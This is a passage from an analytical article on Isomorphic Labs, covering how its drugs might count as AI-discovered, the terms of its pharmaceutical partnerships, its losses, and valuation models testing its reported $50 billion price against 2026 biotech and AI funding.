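| Chemists used computer models of the target | Dorzolamide, for glaucoma | On the market since the 1990s |
| AI suggested a new use for an existing drug | Baricitinib, for COVID-19 | FDA approval in 2022 |
| Physics simulation and machine learning helped select the molecule | Zasocitinib, for psoriasis | FDA decision due in mid-March 2027 |
| AI optimised an antibody for a known target | GB-0895, for severe asthma | Phase 3 results expected from late 2028 |
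| AI found the target and designed the molecule | Rentosertib, for lung fibrosis | Phase 3 results expected in October 2029 |

The first two definitions are too broad to be very useful. Almost every modern drug would meet the first. Baricitinib meets the second because BenevolentAI's software suggested in early 2020 that it might help against COVID-19, but it was already an arthritis drug that chemists had designed without that software.

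Zasocitinib is the borderline case, and the argument over it will grow if the FDA approves it in March. Peter Tummino, head of research and development at Nimbus, said that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound the company identified in 2020. Tummino would gain good publicity from accepting the label, which makes the refusal more credible. The simulations Nimbus relied on calculate physical forces between atoms, whereas IsoDDE and similar models learn patterns from data. Someone who thinks of AI as systems that learn from data would reasonably exclude zasocitinib, although machine learning did play some part in its discovery.

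GB-0895 has a better claim, at least for the design of the molecule. The American company Generate Biomedicines says it used AI to make this antibody bind very tightly and last longer in the body, so that patients would need an injection only every six months. It is now in two Phase 3 trials, each planned for 786 people. The trials are also a sign of how far ahead some of Isomorphic's competitors are in biologics, a field it wants to enter. In August 2026, MedCity News noted that Generate had a second AI-designed antibody in clinical trials while Isomorphic was not yet dosing patients.

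Isomorphic's own drugs would probably fit the strict definition for molecule design, because the company says its engine generates the molecules. The company has not named any targets, so it is unknown whether the drugs would also count as having AI-discovered targets.

Isomorphic is very unlikely to be the first to win an approval. If it gives its first dose in 2027 and the drug then takes the average time, the drug would reach patients in about 2034, or 2037 on IQVIA's more recent figures. Regulators sometimes approve a cancer drug early based on Phase 2 results, which could save several years. Even so, the FDA will have ruled on zasocitinib long before then, and both rentosertib and GB-0895 should have Phase 3 results while Isomorphic's first drugs are still in trials.

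## What pharmaceutical partners pay for

Isomorphic is unlikely to have a drug of its own on the market before the 2030s, so for now its only customers are other drug companies. Eli Lilly, Novartis, Johnson & Johnson and Merck (known as MSD outside North America) have hired it to design molecules. In May, Isomorphic described the first three partnerships as "a significant validation" of its approach. They are at least the closest thing to an outside opinion on IsoDDE from chemists who have worked with its designs.

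### How a partnership pays

The partner brings a target, often one that its own chemists have struggled with, and Isomorphic designs molecules to act on it. At signing, the partner makes an upfront payment, which Isomorphic would normally keep even if the project failed. The partner makes milestone payments when the project reaches agreed goals, such as the first dose in a person or a regulator's approval. If a drug reaches the market, the partner also pays a royalty, a share of the drug's sales.

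Royalties are usually tiered, so the rate rises with sales. Suppose a contract pays 6% on the first $500 million of annual sales, 9% on the next $500 million and 12% on anything above that. A drug with annual sales of $2 billion would earn Isomorphic $195 million a year. These rates are invented, but they fit the range in the Novartis deal. The partner keeps about 90% of sales, from which it has to recover the cost of testing, making and selling the drug.

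| Partner | Announced | Scope | Upfront | Maximum milestones | Royalties on sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lilly | 7 January 2024 | Small molecules, multiple targets | $45 million | $1.7 billion | Up to low double digits |
| Novartis | 7 January 2024 | Small molecules, three targets | $37.5 million, plus some research costs | $1.2 billion | Mid-single to low double digits |
| Novartis (expansion) | 18 February 2025 | Up to three more programmes | Same terms as 2024 | Same terms as 2024 | Same terms as 2024 |
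| Johnson & Johnson | 20 January 2026 | Multiple targets, small and large molecules | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Merck | 19 November 2026 | Small molecules, one cancer target | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Tiered, rates not disclosed |

### From Lilly to Merck

Lilly was Isomorphic's first pharmaceutical partner. Isomorphic Labs (2024) did not name the drug targets or say how many there were. In a separate announcement the same day, Isomorphic Labs (2024) described a similar deal with Novartis, which also agreed to fund some of the research.

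Thirteen months later, Isomorphic Labs (2025) announced that it and Novartis would add up to three programmes "on the same financial terms as the original agreement". It is unclear whether Novartis paid another $37.5 million at once or pays for each programme as it starts, though "up to three" suggests the latter.

The Johnson & Johnson deal is broader and was the first to include large molecules. Isomorphic Labs (2026) said its engine can design drugs including antibodies, peptides (short chains of amino acids) and molecular glues, which make two proteins stick together. Isomorphic does the prediction and design on computers, while Johnson & Johnson runs the laboratory experiments and develops the programmes further.

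Under this division of labour, Johnson & Johnson pays for the slow part. It also finds out in its own laboratories how often IsoDDE's predictions hold up, which is close to an independent test, though a private one.

Merck agreed to collaborate with Isomorphic two days after the Series C. According to Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026), the companies will look for small molecules against a single cancer target "of strategic importance". Isomorphic supplies the designs, and Merck handles preclinical and clinical development, manufacturing and sales. Merck will also provide data sets for the engine, and Isomorphic can help pay for development in return for higher royalties.

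The data may be worth more to Isomorphic than the cash. Besides unpublished structures, drug companies hold records of failed molecules, which rarely appear in public archives. The Merck deal came too late to explain IsoDDE's February scores, but it confirms that at least one partner is willing to share data. It is not public whether Isomorphic may use Merck's data to improve its models in general or only for Merck's target. The narrower arrangement seems more likely, since Merck would otherwise be helping to design drugs for Lilly and Novartis.

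The new money makes it easier for Isomorphic to use its right to share development costs in return for a higher royalty. Suppose a drug costs $200 million to develop, and Isomorphic pays 30% of that to raise its royalty from 10% to 18%. It would risk $60 million for an extra $160 million a year if the drug sold $2 billion a year. A company short of cash could not take that risk often. The option is worth much more if Isomorphic can decide after a successful Phase 2 trial than if it has to decide before the first human dose.

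### Why "nearly $3 billion" meant $82.5 million

Isomorphic Labs (2024) said its first two partnerships could be worth "nearly $3 billion", excluding royalties. The four sums add up to $2.98 billion, but only $82.5 million of that, or 2.8%, is upfront. Endpoints News' *Alphabet's Isomorphic inks first pharma deals with Eli Lilly and Novartis* made the split clear in its headline. Fierce Biotech's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic stacks two new deals with Lilly, Novartis worth nearly $3B* called the Novartis milestones "biobucks", industry slang for money a partner pays only if the work succeeds.

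The Novartis deal is easier to analyze because the number of targets is public. If the milestones are split evenly, each target could earn Isomorphic up to $400 million. The companies have not published the schedule, but such contracts usually pay most of the money at the end. The table uses an invented schedule of that kind and the average pass rates from Sertkaya and colleagues. It also assumes Isomorphic delivers a candidate for every target and that half of approved drugs sell well enough to trigger the last payment.

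| Hypothetical milestone | Payment | Chance of reaching it | Payment × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate ready for preclinical testing | $5 million | 100% | $5.0 million |
| First human dose | $10 million | 68% | $6.8 million |
| Start of Phase 2 | $25 million | 41% | $10.2 million |
| Start of Phase 3 | $60 million | 15% | $8.8 million |
| Approval | $100 million | 8.5% | $8.5 million |
| Sales targets | $200 million | 4.2% | $8.5 million |
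| Total | $400 million | – | about $48 million |

On these assumptions, an average target earns 12% of its maximum. Three would earn about $144 million, and the upfront payment would bring the deal's total to about $181 million, compared with a headline value of $1.24 billion. Much of that money would arrive many years after signing, which makes it worth less today.

The result depends on the schedule and on how good Isomorphic's molecules are. If they passed Phase 2 twice as often as the average drug, Isomorphic would earn about $74 million per target, which is still less than a fifth of the maximum.

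Almost three years after the two deals, Isomorphic has not yet received any payment tied to the first human dose or later stages. It may have earned some milestone payments for earlier research goals, but it has not announced any.

### Revenue and losses

The partners have covered little of Isomorphic's spending, according to its British accounts. The 2022 and 2023 figures below come from Sifted's *DeepMind AI drug discovery spinout Isomorphic Labs quadruples R&D spend* (2024). The 2024 staff count comes from Endole's *Isomorphic Labs Limited*, a summary of the company's filings, and the 2024 loss is an estimate based on the same page.

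| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 43 | 71 | 125 |
| Staff costs | £7 million | £20 million | – |
| Research and development | £12 million | £49 million | – |
| Loss after tax | £17 million | £60 million | roughly £70 million |

The company reported no turnover for 2023. It recorded $583,000 of operating income from Lilly and Novartis, which had signed their agreements in the last quarter of that year, before the public announcements. That is less than 1% of the upfront payments, probably because accountants normally spread an upfront payment for research over the years in which the company does the work, and the work had barely started.

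Isomorphic's 2024 loss can be estimated from its net assets (what it owns minus what it owes), which rose by £110.5 million during the year to £122.6 million. In August, it received £182 million from its immediate holding company, an American entity owned by Alphabet, in what BioPharma Dive described as a share issue. Without a loss, net assets should have risen by the full £182 million, so the shortfall suggests a loss of about £71 million. The true figure could be somewhat higher or lower because of other items, such as staff pay in shares.

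Staff numbers rose by 76% in 2024, but the loss seems to have grown by only about a fifth. Some of the upfront money probably counted as income that year and offset part of the growth in costs. Endole lists turnover for 2024 as unreported, but the company could still have had this income, because it recorded its 2023 partnership income outside turnover.

At the end of 2024, the company had £26 million in the bank, much less than it seemed to be losing each year. But its total assets were £213 million, and some of the rest may have been money held elsewhere in Alphabet. The British accounts may also leave out spending by other group companies, for example on the Massachusetts office.

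These accounts cover a small research company before any outsider had invested in it. The 2025 accounts, due on 30 September 2026, cover the year of the first outside round and the Novartis expansion. Spending has surely risen a lot since 2024. At $1.30 to the pound, the 2024 loss was a little over $90 million, and $5 billion would cover losses of that size for more than 50 years.

At the same exchange rate, the upfront payments from Lilly and Novartis would have covered about one year of losses at the 2023 level. Alphabet's £182 million was nearly three times those payments. The partnerships have covered some of the company's costs, but most of its funding has come from Alphabet and, since 2025, outside investors. The disclosed income is tiny compared with the reported $50 billion valuation.

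### How much the deals prove

The Novartis expansion is the best evidence that a partner found the designs useful. By February 2025, Novartis had seen a year of work on three targets that Isomorphic Labs' *Ambitious challenges demand pioneering collaborations* calls "particularly challenging", and it asked for more. Fiona Marshall of Novartis says on the same page that the work had explored "new chemical spaces" that traditional methods could not reach. This means IsoDDE proposed kinds of molecules that Novartis's chemists would not have found by themselves, though she does not say whether those molecules worked.

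But Novartis also paid no more the second time. In the year between the two agreements, Isomorphic and Google DeepMind had published AlphaFold 3 and Hassabis had won a Nobel prize, so if Isomorphic had a lot of bargaining power, it might have asked for better terms. There may be another explanation, such as an option in the original contract to add targets at a fixed price. Isomorphic may also have cared more about getting difficult targets to work on than about another few million dollars.

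Novartis has paid at least one other AI company more upfront than it paid Isomorphic. In December 2025 it agreed to pay Relation Therapeutics, a less famous London company, $55 million at signing and up to $1.7 billion in milestones, according to Bloomberg's *Novartis Strikes Deal With UK Biotech for Up To $1.7 Billion* (2025). The two deals are not directly comparable, because Relation is to find targets for allergic diseases, and the number of targets may differ. Still, the upfront share was about 3% in both, so Isomorphic's terms look ordinary, with no obvious premium for the AlphaFold name.

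Large drug companies can afford to try several suppliers on this basis. If a project fails in the laboratory, Novartis loses that project's share of a modest upfront payment, some research funding and its chemists' time. Isomorphic bears most of the risk in the design stage, because it pays for most of the computing and the researchers and gets no further money if the project fails.

Once a drug enters trials, Merck pays for them under its deal unless Isomorphic chooses to share the cost. At Sertkaya and colleagues' average costs, taking one drug through all three phases costs about $117 million. By then, the partner has seen the animal data and can stop after any phase. This makes sense for a buyer who thinks the technology might work but doesn't want to pay for it in advance.

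The payments in the two newest deals are secret, so it is hard to tell whether partners have become more confident. Johnson & Johnson and Merck may have paid far more than Lilly did. Companies like to publicise large upfront payments, which makes this less likely, but a partner can also insist on confidentiality to avoid setting a price for its next supplier. Merck's willingness to hand over data is more encouraging than an undisclosed payment. Merck had presumably looked at IsoDDE's results first, and it chose a target that it considers important, although it started with only one.

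If partners are as pleased with their preclinical results as Isomorphic Labs is, they will eventually have to spend much more than any of the disclosed upfront payments. Takeda paid $4 billion for zasocitinib, which Nimbus had already tested in patients. That was nearly 50 times what Lilly and Novartis together paid Isomorphic at signing for work on at least five targets.

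## The reported $50 billion valuation

Isomorphic has not published a valuation for any of its rounds. The $50 billion figure comes from two Bloomberg reports, both based on unnamed sources. The first, on 8 October 2026, described early talks at a valuation of $40 billion to $50 billion. It gave neither the size of the deal nor the investors, as Deutscher noted in *Alphabet spinoff Isomorphic Labs reportedly raising funding at up to $50B valuation* (2026). The company did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, 董 reported in *估值至少达400亿美元！Alphabet旗下AI 药物研发公司Isomorphic Labs正就融资进行谈判*.

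The second report, on 4 November, described a round of about $5 billion at a valuation of about $50 billion. The deal had not closed and the terms could still change, according to Dina. When Isomorphic announced the round on 17 November, it declined to tell Reuters the valuation, MoveTheNeedle.news reported. Two days later, the Chinese press still attributed the figure to earlier media reports, as in 王 (2026), *50亿美元！AI制药最大单笔融资诞生*. No confirmation had appeared by early December.

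The $50 billion figure is probably about right. Bloomberg's sources gave the correct size of the round thirteen days before the announcement, so they evidently knew something about the deal. But people who leak a valuation during negotiations may want it to look high, and the valuation could have changed before the announcement. The many articles that repeat the figure add no further evidence, because they all rely on Bloomberg's report.

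### The price in May

Nobody outside the company knows how much the valuation rose between the Series B and the Series C. 董 reported that Hassabis declined in May to disclose the valuation or Alphabet's stake, and that Alphabet had provided a large part of the Series B.

Only outside estimates of the May valuation are available. The Private Ledger's *The Breakdown*, a newsletter article about the company, cites one of $10 billion to $12 billion after the Series B and another of $15 billion to $20 billion. The table shows the growth those estimates would imply if the Series C valued the company at $45 billion before the new money. It compares the value just after one round with the value just before the next, so the cash from the Series C does not count as growth.

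| Estimated value after the Series B | Share of the company that $2.1 billion bought | Increase by the Series C |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 21% | 4.5 times |
| $12 billion | 17.5% | 3.8 times |
| $15 billion | 14% | 3 times |
| $20 billion | 10.5% | 2.3 times |

Even at the highest estimate, the value of a share more than doubled in six months. The published evidence can't explain the rise, because the IsoDDE test scores date from February and the company has released no drug data since. The new investors may have seen good unpublished results. The May price may also have been low, since Alphabet and Thrive, which already owned shares, were among the main buyers. Or investors may have become keener on AI.

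### How much of the company $5 billion bought

If $50 billion is the post-money valuation, the Series C investors bought 10% of the company. If it is pre-money, the company was worth $55 billion after the round and they bought about 9.1%. Dina wrote that the round "would put" the valuation at about $50 billion, which sounds more like post-money, but reporters do not always make the distinction. At the bottom of the October range, $40 billion post-money, the same investment would have bought 12.5%.

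These figures indicate that Alphabet very probably still owns more than half of Isomorphic. If the lowest Series B estimate is correct and Alphabet bought no shares in the last two rounds, a 100% stake before May would have fallen to 79% after the Series B and 71% after the Series C. Alphabet would therefore still have a majority if it owned a little over 70% before May. Its stake could have been smaller only if the first outside round and any shares for staff had taken up nearly 30% of the company, and selling that much for $600 million would have meant a valuation of about $2 billion. Alphabet also bought shares in every round, which would have limited the fall in its stake.

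### Why the headline can overstate the total

Valuing Isomorphic Labs at $50 billion assumes that every share is worth as much as the new ones. Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev tested this assumption in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020) for 135 American private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They read the terms of each class of shares in legal filings and used a model to estimate what each class was worth. The reported valuations were on average 48% higher than their estimates of fair value, and by those estimates 65 of the companies were worth less than $1 billion.

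The gap arises because new investors often get protections that other shareholders lack. In 30% of the companies, the newest investors had the right to get their money back before anyone else. Some had a guaranteed return if the company went public.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose investors pay $5 billion for 10% of a company that is equally likely to end up worth $80 billion or $2 billion, and they get their $5 billion back first if it does badly. They receive $8 billion in the good case and the whole $2 billion in the bad case, an average of $5 billion, so they have paid a fair price. The other 90% of the shares are worth $72 billion or nothing, an average of $36 billion. The whole company is therefore worth $41 billion, compared with a headline valuation of $50 billion.

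Such a protection is worth more when the range of possible outcomes is wider, and the range is very wide for a drug company with no trial results. Isomorphic will also hold several billion dollars in cash for some time, so if its drugs failed early and the new investors had the right to be paid first, they might recover a good part of their money.

It is not known whether they have that right. Alphabet had little need to offer generous terms in an oversubscribed round, and as the controlling owner it had a reason to refuse them. Gornall and Strebulaev found an average overstatement of 48%. Dividing $50 billion by 1.48 gives about $34 billion, but their average is weak evidence of the value of a British company with a rich parent company.

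### What the drugs would have to be worth

A post-money valuation of $50 billion includes the $5 billion in new cash, which leaves $45 billion for everything else. At most $2.1 billion of that is money left over from May. Nearly all the rest has to come from drugs that Isomorphic develops itself or designs for partners.

A simple formula gives the value today of one drug programme that is about to enter human trials:

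value = p × V / (1 + r)^t − C

In this formula, p is the chance that the drug reaches the market, V is what the drug is worth on the day of approval, r is the yearly return that investors require, t is the number of years until approval, and C is the average cost of the trials. Dividing by (1 + r)^t converts a future sum into its value today. At 10% a year, for example, $5 billion in eight years is worth $2.33 billion today. The rate does not need to be higher to allow for failed trials, because p already accounts for them.

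All the inputs below are illustrative:

- p = 10%, between the industry's success rates of 6.7% on Citeline's figures and 12.5% on the older ones
- V = $5 billion, about what a drug is worth if it earns $730 million a year after costs for 12 years
- r = 10%, close to the 11% that Sertkaya and colleagues used
- t = 8 years, slightly longer than the average time from first human dose to approval in the older data
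- C = $0.1 billion, counting drugs that fail early and never reach the expensive trials

With these inputs, a programme is worth 10% of $2.33 billion, minus $0.1 billion, or about $0.13 billion. It would take about 340 such programmes to reach $45 billion. If the chance of success were 30%, each programme would be worth $0.6 billion and 75 would be enough.

Isomorphic has a little over 20 programmes. If it owned 20 of them outright and all 20 were about to enter trials, they would be worth $2.7 billion at a 10% chance of success and $12 billion at 30%. The assumptions about ownership and stage are too generous, since some programmes belong to partners and some may be little more than a chosen target. So even on an optimistic view, roughly three-quarters of the $50 billion valuation is for drugs that Isomorphic has not started working on.

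#### The inputs that matter most

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Value per programme | Programmes needed for $45 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | $133 million | 338 |
| Chance of success 6.7% | $56 million | 800 |
| Chance of success 20% | $367 million | 123 |
| Chance of success 30% | $600 million | 75 |
| Value at approval $10 billion | $367 million | 123 |
| Six years to approval | $182 million | 247 |
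| Required return 12% | $102 million | 441 |
| Trial cost $50 million | $183 million | 246 |

The chance of success and the value at approval matter most. Doubling either nearly triples the value of a programme, because the expected income doubles while the cost in the formula stays the same. Below a success rate of 4.3%, the average programme loses money, and the success rate for cancer drugs in general is not far above that.

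Speed helps less. Getting a drug approved two years sooner reduces the number of programmes needed by about a quarter, and even that would require faster trials. Faster discovery does not affect the formula, which counts time from the first human dose. It would mainly help by letting the company start more programmes each year.

The table slightly overstates the benefit of a high success rate, because more successes would also raise the average cost of trials. A drug that fails in Phase 1 costs its owner little, but one that keeps succeeding reaches Phase 3, by far the most expensive stage. With Sertkaya and colleagues' costs and pass rates, the average programme entering Phase 1 costs about $39 million, counting those that fail early. If 75% of drugs passed Phase 1 and 70% passed Phase 2, with the later rates unchanged, the overall chance of success would be about 30% and the average cost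 would rise to $71 million. Raising C by the same proportion, from $0.1 billion to $0.18 billion, increases the number of programmes needed from 75 to 87.

#### How many programmes a year

The calculation so far assumes that every programme enters trials today. A programme that starts in five years is worth less now, so a company that spreads out its programmes needs more of them. At a 10% chance of success, Isomorphic would have to start about 50 a year for ten years, beginning immediately. At 30%, it would need 11 a year, or 13 with the higher trial costs.

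Those numbers are large, but not absurd compared with what Hassabis has said. Fifty programmes a year would eventually produce about five approved drugs a year, roughly a tenth of the FDA's usual total for all companies. Isomorphic has not yet put a drug into trials, but in January Hassabis gave a goal of "dozens of drugs each year", which would be about enough to justify the price if he meant drugs entering trials. If the company managed the "hundreds" he mentioned in November, the shares would be cheap.

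The formula also leaves out the cost of the engine. If, as an invented example, Isomorphic spent $1 billion a year on models, computing and laboratories for ten years, the present value of that spending would be $6.1 billion, and covering it would take another 46 average programmes. Each drug designed for a partner would normally bring in less, though it would also cost Isomorphic less.

Most venture investors would probably ask how large the company could become and how likely that is, rather than add up programmes in this way. Eli Lilly's market value has passed $1 trillion, according to The Private Ledger. To earn 10% a year, investors who bought at $50 billion need Isomorphic to be worth about $130 billion in ten years. A 13% chance of it reaching $1 trillion by then, as Lilly has, would be enough, even if it were worth nothing otherwise. They would need a better chance if the company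 sold many more shares in the meantime, which is likely. Most venture firms also want a much higher return than 10%.

### What listed companies are worth

Stock market investors value AI drug companies at a small fraction of $50 billion. Recursion had a market value of $1.80 billion the day before Isomorphic announced its round (Wilder, 2026, *Recursion Pharmaceuticals (NASDAQ:RXRX) Given New $7.00 Price Target at JPMorgan Chase*). Two weeks later, Recursion's shares rose 12% in a day to $3.04 (Insider Monkey, *Recursion Pharmaceuticals (RXRX) is Getting a Double Boost From Analysts, Investors*). The company had agreed with the FDA on the design of a Phase 3 trial for its bowel-polyp drug, and an investment firm had bought $5.7 million of its shares.

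Schrödinger has done better, with its shares reaching a 12-month high of $32.11 on 30 September, as Kearing reported in *Schrodinger (NASDAQ:SDGR) Reaches New 12-Month High* (2026). An American fund's stake of 60,036 shares, which Rich described in *60,036 Shares of Schrodinger, Inc. $SDGR Bought by Calamos Advisors LLC* (2026), works out at about $31 a share. The table estimates the company's market value using its 2025 count of roughly 74 million shares.

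| Company | Date in 2026 | Share price | Market value | Number of such companies that $50 billion would buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursion | 16 November | $2.90 | $1.80 billion | 28 |
| Recursion | 30 November | $3.04 | about $1.9 billion | 26 |
| Schrödinger | 30 September | about $32 | about $2.4 billion | 21 |

Insilico would be an even better comparison because it has an AI-designed drug in Phase 3. But it trades in Hong Kong, and a widely available figure for its value, labeled as US dollars, is probably in Hong Kong dollars, which are worth about an eighth as much.

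Isomorphic's reported valuation is more than 20 times that of either Recursion or Schrödinger, although Recursion has several drugs in clinical trials and Schrödinger's software helped find zasocitinib. Better technology could explain part of the gap, but Isomorphic has only a limited lead over Schrödinger's method in the published affinity tests.

Recursion's low price also reflects its lead drug's disappointing trial result. Before that result, investors could hope that Recursion's approach would work for most diseases. Isomorphic has no human data yet, so its investors can still hope for this, and the lack of trials may even be holding its price up.

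The buyers differ too. Recursion's shareholders can sell freely, and sceptics can bet against the stock by borrowing shares and selling them, hoping to buy them back for less. Both are hard to do with a private company, so Isomorphic's price comes from the investors who wanted to buy, while those who thought it too high stayed away. PitchBook analyst Ben Zercher told BioSpace in May that rounds like Isomorphic's "give tech capital a place to go in biotech", while other investors have moved towards drugs in later stages of testing.

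The stock market is also an imperfect guide to value. JPMorgan cut its target for Recursion from $10 to $7 on 16 November, which was still more than twice the share price, while another research firm rated the shares a "sell", according to Wilder. If analysts disagree that much about a company that publishes accounts and trial results, a valuation of Isomorphic could plausibly be wrong by a factor of two, but probably not by a factor of 20.

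### The case for the price

Isomorphic can reuse its engine for the next drug. GEN, a biotechnology magazine, reports that billion-dollar investments are going into platforms of this kind instead of single drugs, and quotes Jaderberg as saying, "This isn't about developing therapeutics for a particular indication or target." A company whose only drug has a 10% chance of success has a 90% chance of failing. If it has 20 such drugs with independent outcomes, the chance that all of them fail is 12%.

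However, drugs from the same engine are not fully independent, so developing many of them spreads the risk of bad luck but not the risk of a flaw in the platform. If IsoDDE made the same mistake about toxicity in every molecule, or if the company kept choosing targets that matter in mice but not in people, many of the drugs would fail together.

Higher success rates would raise the value most, as the calculation above shows. Companies would also save money on failures. 王 thinks investors are paying for this, since drug companies spend heavily on experiments that lead nowhere. On a personal blog, Dubach considers the argument that IsoDDE's predictions for shape-changing proteins and hidden pockets could also improve success in Phase 2, and calls it "plausible but unproven", which seems fair.

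The industry has enough money to support a company of this size. Dubach cites a McKinsey estimate that generative AI could create $60 billion to $110 billion of value a year in drugs and medical products. To be worth $50 billion at a 10% return, Isomorphic would have to make a profit of $5 billion a year indefinitely, or about 5% to 8% of McKinsey's estimate. This is possible, but drug companies will try to keep most of the value, and so far they have paid Isomorphic fairly ordinary prices.

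Isomorphic's backers are another advantage. A small company often has to sell a promising drug early because it can't afford Phase 3, but Isomorphic probably won't have to. The Private Ledger compares Isomorphic with Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company. In 2022 the investor Chris Hohn said that Waymo's losses were excessive and should fall dramatically, but Alphabet kept paying, and Waymo is now worth $126 billion. Waymo shows that Alphabet can be patient, but it is one success picked from many expensive Alphabet projects, several of which Alphabet closed.

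The Private Ledger also argues that Isomorphic has an edge because AlphaFold 3's terms keep other companies from using it commercially. That argument was good in 2024 but is much weaker now that several open models perform about as well. Any lead Isomorphic still has must come from IsoDDE.

### The case against it

The main objection is that nobody knows whether Isomorphic's drugs work in people. An unnamed biotech executive quoted in The Private Ledger says that many biologists doubt whether computing power can settle basic questions in their field, and that in biotechnology "things either work or they don't". If the $45 billion valuation rests on the 20 or so untested programmes, investors have valued each at more than $2 billion, over half of what Takeda paid for zasocitinib after trials in patients. Otherwise, they have paid mainly for programmes that do not exist yet.

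AI-discovered drugs have so far had better than average results in Phase 1 and average results after that, which implies a success rate of about 10.6%, not 30%. That is close to the illustrative 10% at which Isomorphic needs about 340 programmes. The valuation makes sense only if IsoDDE is much better than the AI behind those earlier drugs, or if the company can start dozens of programmes a year. Investors have paid as though at least one of these is already likely, and both may turn out to be true.

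The missed dates make the second of these harder to believe. Quartz (2026) reported that Hassabis told Bloomberg in May that he "misspoke" when he said AI-designed drugs would be in trials by the end of 2025, and that he had meant preclinical work. If so, the end of 2026 was the company's first real target for a human trial, and it will probably miss that too. Delaying every programme and its costs by a year reduces the programmes' value today by 9%. On $45 billion, that is about $4.1 billion, most of what Isomorphic raised in the Series C.

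## The round in the biotech and AI markets of 2026

Kristin Jensen (2026) wrote in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* that investors have given Isomorphic "the two largest cash infusions in the biotech sector this year". That is true of private rounds. If fundraising by listed companies is included, the Series C is still the largest by a wide margin, but second place depends on whether borrowed money counts as a cash infusion.

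### The largest raises of the year

The rival for second place is Revolution Medicines, a Nasdaq-listed American cancer-drug developer. In April it sold 12.1 million new shares at $142 each, raising $1.725 billion. It also issued $500 million of convertible notes, a kind of debt that lenders can later exchange for shares. Davis Polk's *Revolution Medicines $2.2 billion common stock and convertible notes offerings*, a notice from the underwriters' law firm, combines the two amounts, as does the company's own announcement (Revolution Medicines, 2026). The total is about $125 million more than Isomorphic's Series B, but the share sale alone was $375 million less. Jensen's claim therefore holds for sales of shares but not for all money raised.

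The table compares Isomorphic's rounds with some of the year's other large raises. A follow-on is a sale of new shares by an already-listed company, and an IPO (initial public offering) is a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. The figures for Definium, Parabilis and Kailera come from BioCentury's *Definium’s $805M offering leads follow-on quartet* (2026) and *Parabilis completes $770M IPO as Kardigan lines up in queue* (2026). Those for NewLimit and Beeline come from BioSpace's *5 largest VC rounds of H1 2026* (2026).

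| Company | Month in 2026 | Kind of raise | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic Labs | November | Private, Series C | $5 billion |
| Revolution Medicines | April | Follow-on and convertible notes | $2.2 billion |
| Isomorphic Labs | May | Private, Series B | $2.1 billion |
| Definium Therapeutics | June | Follow-on | $805 million |
| Parabilis Medicines | June | IPO | $770.5 million |
| Kailera Therapeutics | April | IPO | $718.8 million |
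| NewLimit | June | Private, Series C | $435 million |
| Beeline Medicines | April and June | Private, Series A | $426 million |

Revolution and Definium raised their money within days of good Phase 3 results. Revolution sold shares after its drug, daraxonrasib, did well in pancreatic cancer, in what BioWorld called the largest follow-on offering in biopharma history. Isomorphic raised more than the two companies combined without having tested a drug in people. Daraxonrasib blocks RAS proteins, the family that includes KRAS, so Revolution already has late-stage results against the kind of target Isomorphic is thought to be pursuing with its partners.

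The table excludes acquisitions because they pay the acquired company's shareholders and don't fund its research. If they were included, Isomorphic would rank much lower. BioPharma Dive's *Biotech startup funding gap widens despite rebound in VC investment* (2026) counted 38 acquisitions by mid-July, four of them worth more than $10 billion.

The Series C is also the largest private biotech round ever. Altos Labs, which works on rejuvenating cells, had held the record since it launched with $3 billion in January 2022, and the Series C is still much larger after adjusting for inflation. In its review of the first half, BioSpace expected the $2.1 billion Series B to top the fundraising rankings "likely for many years to come", but the Series C overtook it after six months.

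### How much of the year's money went to Isomorphic

Drug-discovery start-ups have raised a record $23.2 billion in 2026, according to *Isomorphic Labs Raised $5 Billion in a Series C* (2026), a hedge-fund news site article that credits the figure to Quartz. It is unclear whether this total includes the Series C, which Isomorphic had announced only the day before. It might not include the Series B either, because some rankings leave Isomorphic out. For example, Buntz (2026) excluded it from *The 50 best-funded biotech companies of 2026* in August because of its corporate structure, although the $2.7 billion it had raised from outside rounds would have put it far ahead of every company on the list.

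| What the $23.2 billion includes | Year's total with both rounds | Isomorphic's share | Left for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rounds | $23.2 billion | 31% | $16.1 billion |
| Only the Series B | $28.2 billion | 25% | $21.1 billion |
| Neither round | $30.3 billion | 23% | $23.2 billion |

So one company took between a quarter and a third of the money, or slightly less if Quartz had left it out entirely.

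Quartz's "record" must refer to a narrower category than the whole biopharma sector, which raised roughly $40 billion in private funding across 1,045 deals in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). If Quartz were counting the same companies, 2026 would be a poor year so far. The average biopharma deal in 2025 was about $38 million, and Isomorphic's Series C was about 130 times as large.

BioPharma Dive published a more carefully defined total for the first half of 2026. It found that at least 68 companies backed by the 26 venture firms it follows raised more than $9.1 billion, the highest first-half sum since the start of 2022. Isomorphic's Series B accounted for 23% of that, and BioPharma Dive warned that the round had "partially inflated" the total.

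Biotechs were also raising a lot of money through IPOs, which had brought in $8.89 billion by 2 November, at an average of $306.6 million each, according to *Milestone Monday* in Capsul News, the trade publication that carries Eluri (2026). That implies about 29 IPOs. Isomorphic's two private rounds together raised 80% as much as all of these IPOs combined.

Investment in AI drug development also surged in China. Huxiu's *AI制药史上最大融资来了* (2026) reports that 44 Chinese companies in the field raised nearly 15.8 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, over three times as much as in all of 2025. This is roughly $2.2 billion, about as much as Isomorphic alone raised in its Series B. Funding was concentrated in China too, where large deals made up almost 60% of the total.

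#### Large for biotech, ordinary for AI

The $5 billion Series C was small by the standards of AI companies. Fortune reported that AI companies took about 80% of the world's venture capital in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Waymo raised more than $188 billion of the quarter's record $300 billion in four deals. The Series C would have been less than 2% of that quarter's total.

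This probably explains much about who led the round. A specialist biotech fund might not have $1 billion to put into a single company, and investing that much would be reckless if it did. A technology investor that has watched AI companies raise tens of billions of dollars at a time may consider the same investment fairly routine.

### An AI label is not enough

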